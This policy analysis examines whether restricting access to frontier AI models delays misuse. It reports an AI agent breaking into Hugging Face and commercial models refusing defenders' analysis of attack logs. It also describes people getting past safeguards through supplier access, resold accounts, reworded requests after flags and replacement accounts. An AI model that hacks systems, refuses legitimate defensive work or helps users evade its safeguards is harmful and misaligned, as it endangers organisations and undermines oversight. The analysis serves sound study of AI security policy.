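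Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. If Bloomberg's account is correct, the access controls failed on their first day and Anthropic did not shut the group out for some time. The group was tiny, however, and apparently more curious than malicious. It also had help from someone with a legitimate connection to the company, which most workers with a private chatbot account do not have, so this was more a conventional security breach than a case of user-led diffusion.

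Leaked weights are worse than unauthorised access to a hosted model, because the developer cannot cut anyone off. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

### Whether the people who matter get through

Anthropic's September report leaves little doubt that dangerous people can use publicly available models. The company found a Russian-speaking espionage group using Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also found criminals using Claude to steal data from companies and demand a ransom.

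Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Anthropic can count only what it detects, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards.

A user who gets past one control may still be stopped by the next. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported region had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, in work that could have made the virus more dangerous. The researcher had got past the regional block but had used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards prevent its stronger models from helping with high-risk biology. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited help, mainly with planning and data analysis.

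The second layer did not always work so well. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because it was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge intentions in work like this, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to known and trusted users.

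Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What a 95 percent block achieves

Suppose a control stops 95 percent of attempts, and a million people each try once to get help with writing scam messages. 50,000 succeed, which is still a lot, but without the control all million would have. If the harm is proportional to the number of people who get help, and the people the control stops don't find help elsewhere, it has prevented 95 percent of the harm.

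Suppose a few determined groups keep trying to get help with a weapon. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| Attempts by one group | Chance of getting through at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If five groups make 20 attempts each, at least one of the 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, a control that looked excellent against scammers does almost nothing to prevent it.

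The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. For example, 5 percent of attempts might succeed because one person in 20 knows a contractor with access, while the other 19 have no way in. Each group then has a 5 percent chance however many times it tries, and the chance that at least one of the five groups succeeds is 23 percent.

Bans also change the result. Say that each failed attempt carries a 20 percent risk that the developer identifies the group and excludes it permanently. A group that keeps trying will eventually either get in or be shut out, and its chance of getting in first is

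0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

If the group can return with a new account after every ban, its chance of success goes back to nearly 100 percent. Bans therefore make little difference unless the developer excludes the people rather than only closing an account.

Premise 3 is therefore too broad. Regional blocks and account bans often fail to keep people from using generally available models, including people whose access matters. Verified access and small early releases have a better record so far, but that record is short, and a single undetected misuse could undermine it.

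### Logging, banning and withdrawing access

A developer that runs its own model can respond after someone gets round its access controls, which nobody could do for LLaMA. There is good evidence that developers do respond. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. In 2026 it also closed accounts belonging to toxin researchers in unsupported regions and to the operators of a network of fake dating apps, and it passed information about some of its cases to authorities and other companies.

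The response can be slow. One group of criminals stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Banning the operators stopped the conversations, but those people had already been deceived. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how long it takes to catch an ordinary offender, or how many it never catches.

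Banned users often come back. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has responded by checking applicants more strictly in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most often to open accounts. The American agencies recommend the more drastic step of subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less. Copiers who are refused know to open another account, but they may not notice slightly worse answers. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake may not notice either, which is the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its hidden restriction on Fable 5.

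## How soon rival and open-weight models supply what is withheld

People don't need to bypass a restriction if another model can do the same job. According to Premise 4, such substitutes arrive before a delay has achieved anything. Whether this is true depends on how long the restricted capability stays exclusive and how much people can do in that time. The length of the exclusive period is easier to measure, at least in cybersecurity, where government institutes have given restricted and open-weight models the same hacking tests.

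A withheld capability may be available from a rival's hosted model or from an open-weight model. The rival can also restrict access to its model, but nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model once people have copies.

### Closed rivals took weeks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

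Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month, and it also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On that measure, Anthropic's lead lasted a few weeks at most.

But AISI's first test had used an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's partners received the newer version, so GPT-5.5 had matched a version they weren't using. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the newer version about seven months ahead of the existing trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough, with overlapping 90 percent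 intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

For most of the people Anthropic had turned away, GPT-5.5 was also a poor substitute, because its public version refused to write exploits that OpenAI's verified users could get. Approved defenders gained most from the competition, since they now had two suppliers. Attackers now had two companies' access controls to try, and needed only one to be weak.

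### Measuring the open-weight lag

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well. The result depends on the test, because a model that solves short puzzles well may still fail partway through a long attack.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models from China, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on short tasks and one long test. The 70 short tasks covered areas such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text)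 per attempt. The long test was The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

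AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than a closed model seven months older, which was not the leading closed model when it was released.

AISI trusts the short tasks more because there are many of them and it has only a few simulated networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the network and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better program around the model might fix the second problem. The simulated networks were also easier than many real ones, with no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms.

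The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than the Opus models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs help little if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

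AISI lists several limits to its work. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It ran them on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ from the advertised prices. It also warns that the results can't be used to predict when open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

That last limit is the most important for staged deployment. The usual measure is the age of the closed models that today's open ones resemble. A developer restricting a new model needs to know how long others will take to match it, and the two periods are equal only if progress is steady. Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of the old trend. If open-weight models had continued to trail that trend by four to seven months, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after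 its announcement, between March and June 2027.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, with the weights to follow by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

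ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and credits it for each stage it reaches towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The highest stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

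Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

The lag in these results depends on the measure. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished the simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its average of 17 steps was close to Opus 4.6's, which gives a lag of five months. Kimi K3 had yet to produce a complete browser exploit, so no lag could be calculated for that task. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so members of the public would have got less from them. They also warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was unusually uncertain, because it came from ExploitBench alone.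 TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners. It scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is more informative because CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a description of an old flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that leading models are already about as good at this as the test can measure.

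In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits unaided. If so, anyone could download a model with comparable abilities less than five months after Anthropic announced and restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic has some interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had predicted this spread. But the conclusion also implies that Mythos Preview's abilities were no longer exclusive, which does little to promote Anthropic's product.

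Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored on Epoch AI's cyber index where closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model still trailed the leading models.

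These findings are compatible, because Fasano and colleagues examined what kinds of tasks GLM-5.3 can do, while Barry's index reflects how well it does across many tests. The lag may be under five months for an attacker who needs one working exploit and can tolerate many failures, but it is longer for a criminal who wants a tool that works reliably against many targets.

Meanwhile, the leading closed models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore has to be measured separately for each restricted capability. By December, they had roughly caught up with what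 Anthropic withheld in April, but there is no sign yet of one that can do what GPT-6 Astra did.

### The case that restriction is already pointless

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless and gave only vague instructions, and the models filled in the gaps. Together they flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got around this by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on a local machine.

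This is a good reason not to expect restrictions on the best models to stop ordinary hacking, but Anthropic did not withhold Mythos Preview for that purpose. Opus 4.5 was on general release throughout, and the hacker's success is not evidence of who could match Mythos Preview at building difficult exploits. When Uren wrote, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored less than a third as high as the leading models on ExploitBench. Uren made the argument about two months too early if GLM-5.3 counts as a substitute, and more than two months too early by Barry's measure.

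Some critics add that restrictions hurt the wrong people. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open-weight models let attackers run long operations unobserved while defenders go without Mythos. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a serious objection to how Anthropic chose its partners, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that restriction is pointless. If defenders can download an equally good model, they lose little by being refused Mythos.

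Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that restricting a model is "necessary but not sufficient", because what an attacker can do also depends on the software around the model. In their experiment, an open-weight model with only 1.2 billion parameters looked for nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program. With a purpose-built system that searched for suspicious patterns, supplied ready-made attacks and checked for crashes, it found all nine. Without those components, it caused no verified crashes and named the right line of code for only two flaws.

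So most of the ability came from the people who built the system. That weakens the case for controlling only models, but it also suggests that restricting a strong model can still hinder people who lack the expertise to build such a system and can't get one from someone who has. The test used only one program, with flaws the researchers already knew about.

Small models have done well on real flaws too. After Anthropic published examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of them. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already pointed to is much easier than discovering it. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code) and five have a serious flaw. A model that flags 80 percent of the flawed functions and 2 percent of the sound ones will find four flaws and raise about 1,000 false alarms.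 A test on only the five flawed functions would show the 80 percent success rate but none of the false alarms.

Still, the sceptics may be right about discovery. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance at exploiting flaws, but not that it was much better than earlier models at finding them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the tools the project had already used. Its advantage in discovery may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

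With enough computing power, an open-weight model can find previously unknown software flaws. Riegler and colleagues describe another team's system, AgentFlow, which repeatedly rewrote the software around an open-weight model to improve its results. It found ten such flaws in a commercial web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. This took 192 specialised processors running for seven days, which is affordable for a government or a large criminal group but not for an amateur working alone.

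The most worrying result involves security fixes, whose code software makers often publish before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model used about $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary of the research, adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26 and took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Each time, the model also found an unpublished flaw, which it needed to escape the browser's protective sandbox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed that flaw.

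The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do this to Chrome and failed. GLM-5.3 was therefore an adequate substitute for attacking one major browser, but not for attacking another on that budget. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards proposes a standard for such comparisons. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a method scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and no extra expertise. Many of the substitutes that critics cite would not meet that standard, because they needed experts to build the supporting software.

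It is also unclear how much harm the spread of these abilities does. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the Mythos threshold and that little seemed to have changed more than a month later. If he was right, the restriction mattered less than Anthropic had suggested, however long other models took to catch up. But by October 30 he was less confident, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because they also increase when defenders find and report more flaws.

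### A lag that developers can lengthen

Open-weight models catch up through their developers' own training or by copying other models' answers, and a developer can leave some abilities out. In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data and exercises while keeping general programming skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the weights by November 4.

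On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the changes scored 90.5 percent. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but that is a modest setback for an attacker who can try again. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the changes reduced the gain in hacking ability without eliminating it. Anyone with the weights could also train the model further on hacking material, although they would need the data, skill and computing power to retrain a very large model.

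The Chinese government may impose limits of its own. In mid-October it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The rules were still a draft open for comment later that month. It is unclear how they would apply to general programming models that are also good at hacking, as most of these models are.

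Such decisions could lengthen the lag considerably, but only if all the leading open-weight developers made them. The lag lasts only until the first capable developer publishes, so Moonshot's caution in October could not undo Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 two months earlier. A developer can also hold back more easily when it expects its rivals to do the same, which is one reason a government rule might achieve more than a company's promise.

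### Outside cybersecurity

Most evidence on the lag in other fields comes from general tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with three months in an October 2025 analysis. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated it at six months to a year, so one institute's estimates vary widely with the date and the method.

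A single model's lag can differ by field. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its lag was therefore six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

Biology is the most important area after cybersecurity, because developers also restrict models over biological risks, but the public evidence is thin. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with potential for misuse. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but acting on an answer about a virus takes a long time and requires a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. Two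 models with the same score on a written test might therefore give a would-be attacker very different amounts of practical help, and nobody has published a comparison of open and closed models that measures this difference.

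## Whether a defender-first release achieves anything before it ends

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had comparable abilities on some measures. According to premise 4, a head start that short ends before it achieves anything. Whether that is true depends on how fast defenders turn early access into working protection and how fast attackers find another model that is good enough.

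### The race in one formula

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a defender-first window as a race. A developer gives a model to selected defenders first and releases it to everyone later. Defenders get a head start only if they finish deploying protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute. A bank that receives the model, for example, doesn't benefit until it makes repairs.

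Defenders finish at a rate μ, so they need 1/μ months on average, and attackers find a substitute at a rate λ. Commey assumes both rates are constant and the two sides are independent. The chance of a useful head start then follows in four steps.

1. The chance that a defender finishes in a very short interval *dt* at time *t* is μe^(−μt) *dt*.
2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt).
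3. The chance of both is the product, μe^(−(μ+λ)t) *dt*.
4. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If attackers need six months on average (λ = 1/6 a month) and defenders need three (μ = 1/3), defenders would win a race with no time limit two times in three. A three-month window multiplies that chance by 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 0.78, so the chance of a useful head start is 52 percent.

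| Average time defenders need | 3-month window | 6-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% | 63% | 67% |
| 12 months | 18% | 26% | 33% |

Doubling the window raises the slow defenders' chance of success from 18 to 26 percent, while halving the time they need, to six months, raises it to 32 percent. A developer whose partners are slow may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by extending the window. Commey gives a more extreme example, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited window succeeds hardly more often.

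Constant rates don't describe the arrival of substitutes or the completion of repairs very well. Substitutes often arrive all at once, on the day a developer publishes a model's weights. If that day came after exactly six months, the fast defenders' chance in a three-month window would rise from 52 to 63 percent. Repairs also take a minimum amount of time. If substitutes still arrived at a constant rate and defenders still averaged three months, but none could finish in the first month, the chance would fall from 52 to 47 percent.

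The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so quick defenders can speed up attacks on everyone who hasn't installed it. GLM-5.3, for example, turned public Firefox fixes into a working attack. Commey also leaves out leaks from the selected group, although unauthorised users apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day.

The formula understates the value of a window in one respect, because it ignores partial success. Suppose a defender needs four months and the window lasts three, with no substitute appearing in that time. The formula counts this as a failure, yet the defender is exposed for one month instead of four. With many defenders, the probability is also the share protected in time. At 18 percent, about 180 of 1,000 hospitals would be protected in time, which would prevent some ordinary crime even if the other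 820 were late.

### When restriction delays the wrong side

A restriction delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. It may therefore delay a volunteer who maintains free software but not an intelligence service, which may be able to steal a model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign model.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the restricted model after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders not selected by the developer find one after about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of those attackers have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of those defenders. An immediate public release would have given more new capability to the defenders than to the attackers, because more defenders would otherwise still lack a substitute. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster, or if the model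 is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Commey recounts, the response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, which meant the attacker had fewer restrictions than the commercial models the defenders had tried. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted model on the defender's own machines as a fallback. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

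Unskilled attackers gain the most from an open release because they usually have no substitute for the model, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, and controlled access rises to 32 percent when the ranges are wider. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

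### Why giving both sides a better model may not help

One objection to restriction is that a public release helps defenders too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) examines this with a game played in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the player's AI model.

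If both sides have Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues' estimates of the average waits add up to about seven weeks for the attacker to build an exploit and ten for the defender to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, building the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks. Keeping the attacker one model behind therefore turns the defender's three-week deficit into a lead of a week or two.

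In the full game, the defender's losses depended more on the gap in AI capability between the two sides than on the level they shared. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent but hardly changed the defender's losses. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, losses fell by 28 percent.

The best window for Mythos Preview was about 168 days when the game contained two flaws, but half as long when it contained one. That is a good reason not to take either length as advice, and Landolt and colleagues don't claim to have found a precise duration. GPT-5.1 estimated their success rates from benchmark results while playing five security experts. The researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves because no public data on it exist. The preference for some head start was more robust than its length, since a head start was the best policy in 80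 to 95 percent of trials that varied the success rates.

For premise 4, however, the game leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a rival could supply attackers before the developer releases its model. In the game, attackers stay a generation behind until that release. A period of 168 days starting at the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended on September 22, weeks after the release of GLM-5.3.

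### Project Glasswing

The largest real test of a defender-first window is Anthropic's early-access scheme. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), names 12 participants: Anthropic itself, three cloud and software companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

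Participants could use Mythos Preview for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in open-source programs and in software they had written themselves. Anthropic offered to cover the first $100 million or so of this use, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. It did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview itself, so the defender-first period had no fixed end date.

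On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many were in industries largely absent from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

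Participants soon found more flaws than people could repair. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), counts more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Mozilla has paid staff and controls its own code. In Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security writer Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check its results.

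By November the open-source figures looked worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, called this "a staggering failure".

The repair rate of 0.6 percent (217 of 37,966) is misleading because Anthropic (2026) counts every crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has checked it. Many of these candidates may not be real flaws, and maintainers may never have heard of others. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. It probably misses other repairs too, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

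Other details in VulnCheck's count are harder to explain away. The maintainers of the program curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had nine still to assess. The number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Some of that rise may be due to Anthropic updating the ledger in batches. VulnCheck attributes it to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, attackers could be finding them too, without a model as good as Mythos Preview.

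### What the disclosure records show

The best evidence on the large partners comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Mosk used the international public record of software flaws, which shows when each flaw became public, which product it affects and often who found it. Companies usually disclose a flaw when they publish the fix.

The study compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch participants and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. It covered the six months before and after the launch. If the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without access, then access caused any extra growth at the Glasswing firms.

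Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 flaws a month per firm, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports from outsiders. Mosk found no such effect when running the same comparison with an imaginary launch a year earlier.

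The firms also seem to have kept up with repairs. They took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But the data cover only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed, so there could be a long queue of repairs that doesn't appear in the public record. Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms.

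The increase in Glasswing firms' disclosures was smaller, about 40 percent, relative to 26 large firms outside China, a group that included security companies, chip makers and banks. The statistical evidence was also weaker. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it leaves out the later months, when the increase relative to the Chinese firms was largest.

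The Chinese firms are an imperfect control group. Most are much smaller than the firms they are compared with, and five of them, led by two makers of internet routers, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may tell foreigners. Mosk notes that these rules date from 2021 and finds no sign that disclosure practices changed around the launch, so the rules could explain a constant difference between the groups but not a sudden one.

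Anthropic also chose partners with large security teams and plenty of AI of their own. Some might have stepped up their search for flaws in the spring of 2026 even without early access. The two groups' disclosures did not clearly diverge before the partners got access, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that did not. Even with a perfect control group, that comparison could not show whether a restricted release protects better than a general one. Under a general release, the Glasswing firms would also have had the model and would presumably have found many of the same flaws. The study is good evidence that access helps defenders, but the case for excluding everyone else depends on what attackers would have done with the model.

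Mosk finds that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of the firms' flaws exploited within a month of disclosure was about 1.4 percent before the launch, and it then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. That fall doesn't show that the launch prevented attacks, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws. If attackers exploit 7 flaws out of 400 and later 7 out of 800, the share halves.

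Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive and attributes it to dilution. Exploitation is also too rare for the counts to reveal a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they can rule out a doubling. Any benefit might take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before the launch. The firms may have fixed flaws that attackers would have found in 2027, or flaws that nobody would ever have used.

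Defenders had about four months between the launch and the release of GLM-5.3. Mosk's two estimates imply very roughly 600 to 1,900 extra disclosures by the 13 firms in that time, most presumably with fixes. Premise 4 is therefore wrong if "achieved anything" means repairs, but nobody knows yet whether the defender-first release reduced successful attacks.

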